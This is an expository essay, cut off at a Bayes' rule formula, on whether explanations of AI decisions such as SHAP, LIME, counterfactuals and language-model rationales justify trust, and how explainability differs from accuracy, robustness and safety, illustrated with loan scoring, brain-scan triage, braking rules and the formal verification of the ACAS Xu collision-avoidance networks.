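# Whether explanations of AI decisions justify confidence in them, and how explainability differs from safety

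## What an explanation of an AI decision is

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, given to a person, of why an AI system produced a particular output or how it produces outputs in general. Explainability is the degree to which people can get true and usable explanations of a system's outputs. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help make decisions about people. Those people often ask for explanations, as do the staff who work with the systems and the authorities who supervise them. Many ask because they want to know whether to trust the decision. Laws on AI often list explainability alongside accuracy, robustness and safety.

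People wanted explanations of AI decisions before present-day machine learning existed. MYCIN, a program written in the early 1970s to diagnose blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written every rule by hand. Most AI systems today use patterns that a training procedure found in data, and nobody wrote those patterns down.

### Trained models and opacity

A bank that lends to private customers might describe each applicant by a list of numbers, x, such as yearly income, debts and years in the present job. The bank's model is a function f that turns x into a score f(x), and the bank grants the loan if the score reaches a threshold t. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup for both loans and medical diagnosis. Training sets the function's parameters, the adjustable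 quantities that determine how f computes the score. To train a neural network, a computer runs f on past applicants whose repayment record the bank knows, measures how far the scores are from the actual outcomes, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but do not normally choose the final values of the parameters. They therefore do not wholly determine how the model solves its problem. Zednik also considers this an advantage, since training can find solutions that a programmer would probably have missed.

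A small function of this kind is easy to follow, but lenders often want a large one because it predicts better. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications, each with eleven predictors. The model combines 1,650 decision trees, some of them up to eight questions deep, with a neural network, and a second, smaller network merges the results. Although anyone can read a single tree, nobody can keep all of them in mind along with how their outputs combine.

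People can call a model opaque, or a black box, even when nothing about it is hidden. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that a neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because anyone with the parameters can redo every step of the arithmetic. But a person cannot take in all those steps as a whole. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) contrasts the opaque trained network with the training procedure, which is understood well enough that students in a first course often have to program it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that training is opaque too. It separates "prediction opacity", our poor grasp of the learned function, which is what a refused applicant faces, from "learning opacity", our poor grasp of the process that produced that function.

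Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik defines a system as opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for explaining what it does. The same model can therefore be more opaque to a bank clerk than to the engineer who built it. Secrecy also makes systems opaque. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial supervisors, cites a British survey in which half of the responding firms only partly understood the AI they used because they had bought it from someone else. Large language models add a further difficulty because they have billions of parameters and choose each successive piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

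### One refused loan, explained in five ways

Suppose the bank refuses a woman who earns 31,000 a year, owes 5,000 and has been in her job for two years. What she could learn about the refusal depends on the model and on the method of explanation.

**The full rule.** The bank may use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole computation, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard. Suppose the bank's scorecard gives one point for every 1,000 of income, subtracts two for every 1,000 of debt, adds three for every year in the job, and requires 30 points for a loan. The applicant gets 31 − 10 + 6 = 27 points. She can check the sum and work out the result for any other applicant. People can no longer follow such a model if it grows too long, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate of about seven rules as the limit.

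The other four kinds of explanation are used when the model is too large for this. Most are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the opaque model has given its output.

**A feature attribution.** This gives each input, or feature, a score for its share in the output. The most widely used method is SHAP, which borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint gain among players. In effect, it starts from the values of other applicants, puts in this applicant's values one at a time, notes how far the output moves at each step, and averages over the different orders in which the values could go in. The resulting scores add up to the difference between her output and the average output. For a model as simple as the scorecard, one can do the calculation by hand, given what the average applicant looks like:

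| Feature | This applicant | Points | Average applicant | Points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 31,000 | +31 | 36,000 | +36 | −5 |
| Debt | 5,000 | −10 | 4,000 | −8 | −2 |
| Years in job | 2 | +6 | 3 | +9 | −3 |
| Total | | 27 | | 37 | −10 |

The attribution for income is negative, although income earned her 31 points, because SHAP measures against the average. This shortcut isn't available for a large model, so SHAP has to query the model many times. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, needed about 440 queries for each applicant with 21 features. LIME, another common method, makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear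 model are the attribution.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "With 3,000 more in income, you would have been accepted." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed statements of this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Each statement gives the values that led to the score and other values that would have led to a different score, with everything else held constant. Ideally, the change is the smallest that would produce the different score. In the notation above, a computer can search for a point close to x at which f reaches t without looking inside f.

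Finding the smallest change, however, requires a way to compare changes. On the scorecard the applicant could also have passed with 1,500 less debt or one more year in her job, and the model doesn't determine which of these is closest to her present situation. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals for this reason. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) would have the bank offer the change that the applicant herself considers least burdensome. It also notes that the change in a counterfactual is sufficient for the other outcome but not necessary.

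**A written rationale from a language model.** A language model can write a rationale such as "Your income is rather low for this loan, and you have not been in your present job for long" in either of two roles, which *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) calls the translator and the autonomous explainer. A translator turns attributions from another method into prose. Pratama and Tseng gave theirs the predicted probability, the applicant's details and the four strongest factors with their signs, among other things, and asked for two or three sentences without jargon or numerals. In an illustration from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), an applicant has SHAP values of −0.35 for credit score, −0.25 for income, −0.15 for debt and +0.10 for length of employment. The reply to her covers the first three factors but omits length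 of employment, which had counted in her favour.

An autonomous explainer works without such a list and may even be the model that made the prediction. For example, AlMarri and colleagues gave language models a borrower's data and asked, in a single request, for the probability of full repayment and a brief explanation of the estimate. They treated the explanations as unverified claims. Many language models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and readers often take this for an explanation too.

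**An account of internal computation.** Researchers look inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name. In the bank's model, they might find a group of units that becomes active when repayments would take up much of an applicant's income. If switching off the group raises the refused applicant's score above the threshold, they have evidence that the size of the repayments relative to income helped cause the refusal. Zednik remarks that deep networks often learn representations that do not correspond neatly to individual parameter values, and that these representations may matter far more to an explanation than any list of connection weights.

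### One decision or the whole model

The scorecard explains this refusal and every other decision the bank could make with it. Most of the other explanations are local, meaning they concern one output. The applicant's counterfactual holds for her, but someone with the same income and different debts may need a different one. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. Pratama and Tseng build a rough one from local explanations by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP score over a hundred applicants. The averages show which features weigh most overall, but not in which direction they pushed the result for any one applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect customers to want local explanations, and developers, validators and regulators to care more about global ones.

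*Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, uses the word more broadly and lists six types of explanation. The first, the "rationale explanation", gives the reasons for the output. The other five cover who is responsible for the system, what data went into it, and what its makers did about fairness, about safety and performance, and about its effects on people. An organisation could supply much of this, including test records, without knowing why its model made any particular decision. From here on, "explanation" means only an account of the outputs themselves.

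### Who asks, and what for

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is interpretable. They distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to a model. For most purposes, these can be reduced to four: developer, user, affected person and regulator.

Developers want to find faults and improve the model. An engineer at the bank who sees a large attribution on the date of birth may discover that someone typed it in the wrong format. Accounts of internal computation also help developers, since repairing a model requires knowing which part to change. Developers also seem to be the main users of explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), which draws on interviews with people at organisations that use these methods, found that engineers and data scientists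 mostly used local explanations to check models before release, and that few organisations showed them to the people affected.

The user is the loan officer, who has to decide whether to rely on the score in a given case. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the purpose of such decision-makers as forming appropriate trust in the AI. Some of what they need is basic. In Zednik's version of the loan example, a back-office employee has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk.

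Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help the applicant understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. They hold that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. In many places the law gives her some right to reasons. Past borrowers, whose records were used to train the model, may also want to know how those records affect decisions about other people.

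Regulators and auditors check compliance, so they want to know, for instance, whether the model has learned to treat a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk. A refused applicant could hardly find this out from her own case. Pratama and Tseng add that a supervisor has an interest in whether the reason a bank gives is the one that produced the decision.

These purposes can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game a model they understand well. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formal documentation regulators ask for can conflict with end users' wish for simplicity and managers' wish to build trust.

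### The claim about trust

For nearly all of these audiences, explanations are supposed to build trust. Zednik writes that people are less likely to trust machines and cede control to them when they do not understand how the machines work. Wachter and colleagues call trust essential for society to accept algorithmic decisions, and propose counterfactuals as a way to build it. Leslie and Briggs go further and maintain that no one can ensure that an opaque system processes data robustly, reliably and safely. Banking supervisors raised a similar concern long before current models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recall that in 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that a black box could give no confidence in its credit ratings if the bank's own staff did not understand it well.

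Zednik's remark is about how people behave, and so about whether explanations *raise* trust. Experiments could test this by showing loan officers a model's scores with and without explanations and counting how often they follow the scores. The remark by Leslie and Briggs is about whether explanations *justify* trust, which depends on whether the evidence gives anyone good reason to rely on an opaque model, however they feel about it.

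The confidence an explanation produces could differ from the confidence it justifies. A well-written rationale might persuade a loan officer to follow a wrong score, and a table of attributions might contain a clear sign of a fault but go unread at the bank. When Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand, they could be predicting supervisors' distrust or endorsing it.

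## Accuracy, robustness, safety and explainability as separate properties

Leslie and Briggs connect explainability with robustness and safety when they maintain that no one can ensure that an opaque system works robustly and safely. Whether they are right depends partly on how these terms are defined. Many organisations take their definitions from the joint standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or from the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. The table below phrases each property as a question and lists what one must specify to answer it.

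| Property | Question | What one has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output correct? | The model and a population of cases |
| Robustness | How well does performance hold when inputs or conditions change? | The model, a measure of performance and a set of changes |
| Safety | How probable is harm, and how severe? | The whole system, its use and the level of risk that people accept |
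| Explainability | Can people get true and usable explanations of the outputs? | The model, the explanation and the audience |

### The definitions

Accuracy is the probability P(f(X) = Y) that a model f gives the correct answer Y for a case X drawn at random from a stated population. Testers estimate it by running the model on a sample of cases whose answers they know. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes a broader definition from an ISO/IEC specification, "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values", which also suits a model that estimates a price or a temperature. NIST adds that the test set should represent the conditions of expected use. A bank's model might be right about 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones, so its overall accuracy would depend on the mix of applicants.

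For robustness, NIST again uses an ISO/IEC wording, the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This doesn't specify which circumstances count. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) treats robustness as inseparable from the domain, the set of possible inputs the network is meant to handle. A face detector's domain might include only mostly visible faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels. The tester states which changes to inputs within the domain should not affect the output. For example, a network that correctly labels a photograph as a car might have to give the same label when the photograph is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. A draft for a later part of the same standard refers to invariant output under "specified perturbations".

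For an input x made up of numbers, testers often write the requirement like this:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε

Here ε is the largest change the tester will allow. The requirement is local because it concerns one particular x, whereas a global requirement covers all possible inputs. A model can meet the requirement even if f(x) is wrong. For example, a model that refuses every loan applicant meets it perfectly. Robustness in the full sense therefore also requires good performance to maintain.

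ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on society's current values, so measurements alone can't establish whether a system is safe. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) applies the same definitions to AI. NIST's definition sounds stricter, and hardly any car would meet it if it were read literally: under defined conditions, a system should not lead to a state in which life, health, property or the environment "is endangered".

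Both wordings tie safety to the conditions of use. Under the 2014 guide, designers should also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the supplier did not intend but could have predicted. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system in use, including the people who work with it, and the function f is only one part of that system. Medical diagnosis and driving are better examples than a wrongly refused loan, which is hardly a safety matter under the guide's definition of harm because it injures nobody and damages no property.

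Safety also differs from security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, argues that Chinese engineers, who now use one word for both, should use two. In Zhao's account, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in its surroundings may do to the system.

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines explainability as a property of an AI system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This definition includes the audience, as Tomsett and colleagues would insist. Suppose the bank replaces a loan officer with a colleague who has studied statistics and can read the table of attributions. The model is now more explainable to its user, but it makes the same errors as before. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in the survey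 *Trustworthy AI*, leave the audience out and describe explainability as understanding how a model makes its decision. NIST distinguishes explainability, "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", from interpretability, which concerns what an output means given the system's purpose.

NIST and ISO/IEC also differ on how explainability relates to trust. NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, so on its view a system becomes more trustworthy by becoming explainable. For ISO/IEC, the overarching goal of explainability is to *evaluate* how trustworthy a system already is, and people may find that it isn't trustworthy. NIST does accept that a system can have one of these properties without another, since it counts accurate but opaque systems, and inaccurate but transparent ones, among those it considers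 undesirable.

### A more accurate model can be less safe

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that detect bleeding in brain scans. It tests both on the same 100,000 scans, of which 2,000 show a bleed. Model A misses 200 bleeds and raises 800 false alarms, so it is 99% accurate. Model B misses only 10 bleeds but raises 2,990 false alarms, so it is 97% accurate. A model that called every scan clear would miss all 2,000 bleeds and still be 98% accurate, which is higher than B.

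Whether A or B is safer depends on how much harm their errors cause. If a doctor checks every alarm and clears the false ones, a false alarm takes a few minutes to clear, while a missed bleed can kill the patient. Let m be the average harm from a missed bleed and c the average harm from a false alarm. The total harm is 200m + 800c for A and 10m + 2,990c for B. B does less harm if 190m is greater than 2,190c, that is, if a missed bleed is at least about twelve times as bad as a false alarm, which is surely true when a doctor checks the alarms.

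In a different use, the same figures could favour A. If an alarm led straight to surgery, B would send 2,990 healthy people to the operating theatre. Even with a doctor checking the alarms, B's advantage isn't guaranteed. B raises 4,980 alarms, 60% of them false, and a doctor who sees that many may become careless. If she wrongly dismissed a tenth of B's correct alarms, the hospital would miss 209 bleeds, 199 because of her and 10 because of B. That is more than it would miss with A and a doctor who dismissed none of A's correct alarms.

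The accuracy of the two models stays the same throughout. NIST recommends that testers measure false positives and false negatives separately and consider how people and the AI work together. The hospital in this example would need both kinds of information and a judgement about how bad each error is.

### A rule can be easy to understand and still dangerous

Suppose a car follows a single rule: brake at 8 metres per second squared when an object is within 20 metres. Anyone can understand the rule, and an explanation of any braking decision would be complete and true. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), this is 100/16, or about 6 metres, so the car stops well before it reaches a stationary object. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it is 900/16, or about 56 metres, so the car hits the object at around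 24 metres per second (about 87 km/h).

The rule works for stationary objects when the car is travelling at up to about 18 metres per second, provided that the sensor responds at once and the road is dry. An engineer who understands the rule can work out this limit, so the explanation is useful to her. But she also needs to know how fast the car will go and how cars brake, which the rule doesn't include. A passenger could know the rule and not notice that it fails at higher speeds.

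Telling drivers about the limit would be a poor solution. The ISO/IEC guide on safety requires designers to reduce a risk first through a safer design, then through guards and protective devices, and only then through information for users. This information must not replace the other two measures, because people might not follow it. A safer design here would make the car start braking at a distance that depends on its speed, v²/(2a) plus a margin. This rule is slightly harder to explain than the old one.

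### Accurate models can fail when inputs change

Test accuracy is an average over cases like those in the test, so it can hide weaknesses that matter when the cases change. Suppose a car's camera system recognises pedestrians correctly 99% of the time by day and 70% of the time by night, and nine tenths of the test pictures show daylight. Its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 96%. A taxi company that uses the car only at night gets 70% accuracy from the same model. Researchers call this change in the mix of cases a distribution shift. According to Li and colleagues, it is why developers of self-driving cars put much effort into performance at night and in rain. They add that the equipment can also cause problems, for instance when a sensor that measures distance with laser beams picks up the beams of other vehicles.

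Nobody intends the changes in those examples, but people can also alter an input on purpose to make a model get it wrong. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. A simple linear model shows how such a small change can work. Suppose the model computes a score from 150,000 numbers that describe a picture, and each number has a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. If random noise changes every number by 0.01 up or down, each change moves the score by 0.0001. Most of these movements cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.04. But someone who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that all the movements add up, which moves the score by 15. Neural networks aren't linear, but they often behave in a similar way over short distances.

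An ordinary accuracy test would almost never include such a picture, because these pictures almost never arise by chance. A system can therefore be highly accurate on natural cases and still be wrong on inputs very close to each of them. Li and colleagues also describe attacks in the physical world, such as patterned glasses that mislead a face recognition system, and attacks that plant misleading examples in the training data.

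Developers can defend a model with adversarial training, which adds altered inputs, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. Li and colleagues cite research in which it lowered accuracy on ordinary test data, but also work linking robustness to small changes with better performance on new cases. One explanation they report is that robustness to attacks corresponds to a data distribution different from the natural one. Accuracy and robustness can therefore conflict, as NIST also notes, but they don't always.

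### People can prove things about networks they cannot explain

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover all the changes that a system should withstand, while tests can cover only some of them. As ISO/IEC's robustness standard describes it, the developer writes a mathematical model of every possible behaviour of the system and states a requirement in the same form. A program then checks whether the system can violate the requirement, and produces a proof that it cannot, a counterexample, or no answer.

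The bank's scorecard is simple enough to verify by hand. The refused applicant has 27 points and needs 30, and every 1,000 of income gives her one point. An error of up to 1,000 in her recorded income could not have led to the refusal, because her score would have stayed between 26 and 28 for every income in that range. This can be shown without trying the incomes one by one. If the error could be as large as 3,000, an income of 34,000 is a counterexample, because it gives her exactly 30 points.

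In neural networks the calculation is harder. A common type of unit, called a ReLU, passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once the case for every unit is fixed, the network is linear and about as easy to check as the scorecard. But a network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids checking most of them. The program at first leaves out the rule that links each unit's input to its output, then repairs violations one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the repairs for a unit keep failing.

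Katz and colleagues applied their program to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether and how sharply to turn. The original design looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. To save space, engineers had trained 45 networks to replace the table. Each had 300 ReLU units and used the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft as inputs. One requirement was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved this for 42 of the networks, for every combination of inputs within stated limits, including a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. The program found a counterexample to another requirement, and in a few cases it ran out of time.

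The team checked ten requirements, each for a limited range of inputs and some for only one network, so they did not prove that aircraft with these networks would never collide. They also assumed that the sensors report positions correctly and that the aircraft follows the advice. The program used rounded arithmetic, which leaves some room for error. Still, the team established a fact about the behaviour of an opaque network that matters for safety, without explaining any of its decisions, such as why it recommends a left turn in one situation and a right turn in another. This counts against the strongest reading of Leslie and Briggs's claim.

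It counts less against a weaker reading, because ACAS Xu suited the method unusually well. ISO/IEC's standard mentions air traffic collision avoidance as an example of a field where the inputs have a clear meaning, so people can define a valid range for each one and state requirements that hold for all inputs. This is much harder with pictures, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore mostly prove local requirements, such as that no small change to one particular picture changes its label, and these guarantees don't extend to other pictures.

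Verification programs have improved a great deal since 2017. Research groups compare theirs at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, and by 2025 its problems included image classifiers with millions of parameters. Large language models are much larger, with billions of parameters. According to the ISO/IEC standard, formal methods are applicable to all types of neural network but can have difficulty with scale. Even a much faster program would need a precisely stated requirement to check. "Do not advise 'clear of conflict'" can be written as a comparison between output numbers, but nobody has such a formula for "do not give dangerous medical advice".

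### How the properties depend on one another

Although the four properties are separate, a change in one often affects another. In many uses, a system is safe only if its model is accurate and robust enough. A car that fails to recognise pedestrians in the rain will injure people unless a separate safeguard stops it. Designers can often add such safeguards. ISO/IEC's report on functional safety covers non-AI safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and supervisory functions that keep a system's behaviour within safe limits. A warehouse robot that chooses poor routes all day can still be safe if a simple switch cuts its motor whenever a person enters the aisle.

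Explainability helps with safety mostly by providing evidence of whether a system is safe. NIST writes that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate or secure, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is. ISO/IEC's report on functional safety makes a similar point in more detail. Where scientists understand how the relevant quantities depend on each other, engineers can build a transparent and sufficiently complete model and use it to demonstrate that the system meets the safety requirements. Without that understanding, this is hard to demonstrate. Completeness matters as much as transparency, because a perfectly transparent model can still omit a relevant quantity, as the braking rule omits speed.

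Explanations can also lead to a safer system, because developers use them to find faults. For example, doctors who could read a model for pneumonia patients noticed that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk. ISO/IEC names safety, reliability and robustness as properties that developers can improve in this way. The system improves only if developers fix the faults they find.

*Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making* (Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues, 2021) shows how an explanation can point to a weakness in a model. The researchers trained ten decision trees to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. For each tumour, a program looked for the smallest change to the measurements that would change the model's classification. It searched a small region around the actual values and, if it found nothing, enlarged the region by 1% and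 tried again. The result is a counterfactual explanation, with a mathematical guarantee that the classification stays the same throughout the last region the program ruled out.

The team compared these explanations with attributions from LIME and SHAP. Two measurements of the concave parts of a tumour's outline ranked high with both methods. For correctly classified tumours, the changes needed to alter the classification often included very small changes to these two measurements. A third measurement, which also ranked high with both methods, had to change more. A developer who saw only the attributions would know that all three mattered, but not that an error in measuring the first two was more likely to change a diagnosis. Morales and colleagues suggest that a doctor could repeat a test if a small change in its result would change the prediction, and that an engineer could choose sensors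 precise enough for each measurement. These proposals are reasonable, but the study used a single data set and a small model, and did not test whether doctors or engineers make better decisions with such explanations.

An attacker also looks for the smallest change that leads to a different output, and Li and colleagues call the smallest adversarial change a core measure of robustness. An applicant can thus use the same calculation to learn what to improve, a developer to find where the model is fragile, and an attacker to work out how to deceive it. The change is useful to the applicant only if she can really make it, because getting the loan by falsely reporting an income 3,000 higher would be fraud.

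Explanations can make a system less secure. ISO/IEC warns that disclosing some aspects of a system can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements. Li and colleagues describe attacks designed to learn about a model, and point out that this knowledge is useful for making adversarial examples. A detailed explanation may give an attacker some of that knowledge without such an attack.

A security failure can make a system unsafe. Zhao imagines a self-driving car whose developers have argued that they have a measure against every hazard they identified. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. The developers' argument then fails, even though they may have analysed the hazards they knew of correctly. A manufacturer can reduce such risks by showing detailed explanations only to its own engineers and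 to inspectors, but passengers and other road users then learn less about the system their safety depends on.

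## When an explanation justifies confidence

A loan officer can be confident that a credit model is accurate, that it will stay accurate in a recession, or that it doesn't penalise people for their place of birth. A good reason to be confident in one of these properties may be no reason to be confident in another. Whether an explanation justifies her trust therefore depends on what she trusts the model to do, and on whether her trust would change if the model could no longer do it.

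### Trust that depends on what the system can do

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) use "contract" to mean anything a person expects of a system, whether or not it is written down. One contract could be to predict repayment correctly, and another to treat applicants of different races equally. They define trusting a model to keep a contract as believing that it can and accepting that you are vulnerable if it doesn't. Trust therefore requires risk, so a loan officer who trusts a model's scores must think that a wrong score is possible and would be bad for her, for instance because the applicant might default.

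A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is an attitude of the person and trustworthiness is a property of the model, so either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that someone could, at least in theory, change the person's trust by changing the model's ability to keep the contract.

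Suppose a well-funded company builds an accurate model with a polished interface. An officer who trusts the model because of the interface is right to expect good scores, as long as the company spends money on both. But her trust is unwarranted, even though nothing has gone wrong, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. A neat table of attributions could create the same unwarranted trust.

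Distrust is also warranted if it results from a model's inability to keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as a success when it exposes a bad model and so lowers trust. In an experiment that only measures whether explanations raise trust, the same explanation would count as a failure.

One proposed test is to measure how much people trust a model, change its real ability, and measure their trust again. Experimenters could handicap the model, improve it, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. Suppose loan officers who see scores with attributions follow 85% of the scores. The experimenters then swap in a much worse model without telling anyone or changing the screen layout. If the officers now follow 84% of the scores, hardly any of their trust depended on what the model could do, whereas a drop to 50% would mean that much of it did.

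Jacovi and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and they describe methods for evaluating warranted trust as underdeveloped. The officers would need to have something to lose, because asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. In seven language datasets used to study explanations, Jacovi and colleagues found only two or three tasks that demanded real effort and had something at stake. Timing could also be a problem, because loans can take years to fail. Officers who judge a model by its results could not react within a short experiment, even if their trust would follow the model's ability in the long run.

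### Trust and reliance

The definition only makes sense if people can trust a machine, which many philosophers deny. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes trust between people as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. A patient whose doctor ignored her interests can reasonably feel betrayed and demand an apology, but it would be odd to demand one from a light bulb that stopped working.

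Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people rely on AI systems, as they do on a light bulb, but don't trust them. In Ryan's view, people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but this isn't trust because the system has no goodwill towards them and can't be held responsible. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning as a short argument. Only something with the right motivations, goodwill or moral obligations can be trustworthy; AI systems have none of these; so AI systems cannot be trustworthy. If the argument is sound, neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI systems. Zanotti and colleagues quote Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, who called the idea of trustworthy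 AI "conceptual nonsense".

Jacovi and colleagues reply that people attribute intentions to AI systems, so "reliance" describes their attitude poorly. Many users probably do attribute intentions to AI, but Ryan would call their attitude misplaced trust. Others reject the assumption that trust in machines must resemble trust in people. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, defend an account of trust that also covers non-human agents. Zanotti and colleagues prefer two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI, with a common core. Both kinds of trust matter under risk, and both require reliability and something more. For a doctor this might be goodwill, while for an AI system it includes fairness and respect for people's autonomy. Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, treat an AI system as part of an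 institution, and call it trustworthy if it is competent, responds to the morally important facts, and provides public evidence of both.

The dispute matters for responsibility. Ryan fears that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. The dispute matters much less for the value of explanations, because an officer who merely relies on a model also needs grounds for doing so. Anyone who accepts Ryan's argument can replace "trust" with "reliance" in the definition of warranted trust and in the three-step test. Ferrario (2026) takes a similar approach in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treating reliance as the basic relation and trust as a property of it that comes in degrees. Ferrario proposes that researchers change a system's capabilities and measure how people's reliance changes, and doesn't expect philosophers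 ever to agree on the word "trust".

### Confidence from reasoning and from results

According to Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning, which they call intrinsic trust, or from its behaviour, which they call extrinsic trust. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies or because the doctor's past diagnoses were right. Extrinsic trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it, and only a model that can keep the contract should be able to pass that evaluation. Trust based on an expert's opinion is also extrinsic. For example, a loan officer has extrinsic trust in the credit model if she relies on the verdict of an engineer who inspected its reasoning and approved of it.

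Explanations are meant to produce intrinsic trust, which requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning process and that this process match her prior ideas of how to reason about the task. If a layperson reads a small decision tree for a task that needs expert knowledge, only the first requirement is met, because she can follow every branch but cannot judge whether the branches make sense. Sometimes a modest standard for judging the reasoning is enough. For example, a person who knows little about a text classifier may still be sure that the number of commas should not affect its decision. Jacovi and colleagues add that an explanation can be accurate and easy to understand but irrelevant to what the user cares about.

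They also describe a case in which an explanation helps even though the model performs no better than chance. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and a credit model is correct for half of all applicants. An explanation reveals that the model treats the two groups differently, and that it is correct for 80% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed. The officer can now do better by following the model for salaried applicants and doing the opposite for the self-employed. The explanation doesn't change the model, but it lets her anticipate when the model will be right.

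An explanation can add to an accuracy figure by helping people tell which outputs are likely to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues go further and conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. That is too strong as a general definition, since a model that is right 99% of the time deserves a lot of confidence even if nobody can predict its errors. Jacovi and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities can also help people tell which outputs to trust. If 70% of applicants given a 70% chance of repayment do repay, a loan officer knows which outputs are more doubtful without seeing any reasons.

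### How much confidence an explanation adds

Warranted trust can still be too strong or too weak. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, observe that a causal link between trust and trustworthiness does not justify any specific level of trust. An officer might believe that a model is right 95% of the time when its accuracy is 80%, then lower her estimate to 85% when its accuracy falls to 60%. Her trust responds to the model's ability, but she is overconfident both times. They therefore want warranted trust to be justified too, which means that the person has good grounds for believing the system is trustworthy.

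Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an explanation can contribute to these grounds:

P(right | convincing) = P(convincing | right) × P(right) / P(convincing)

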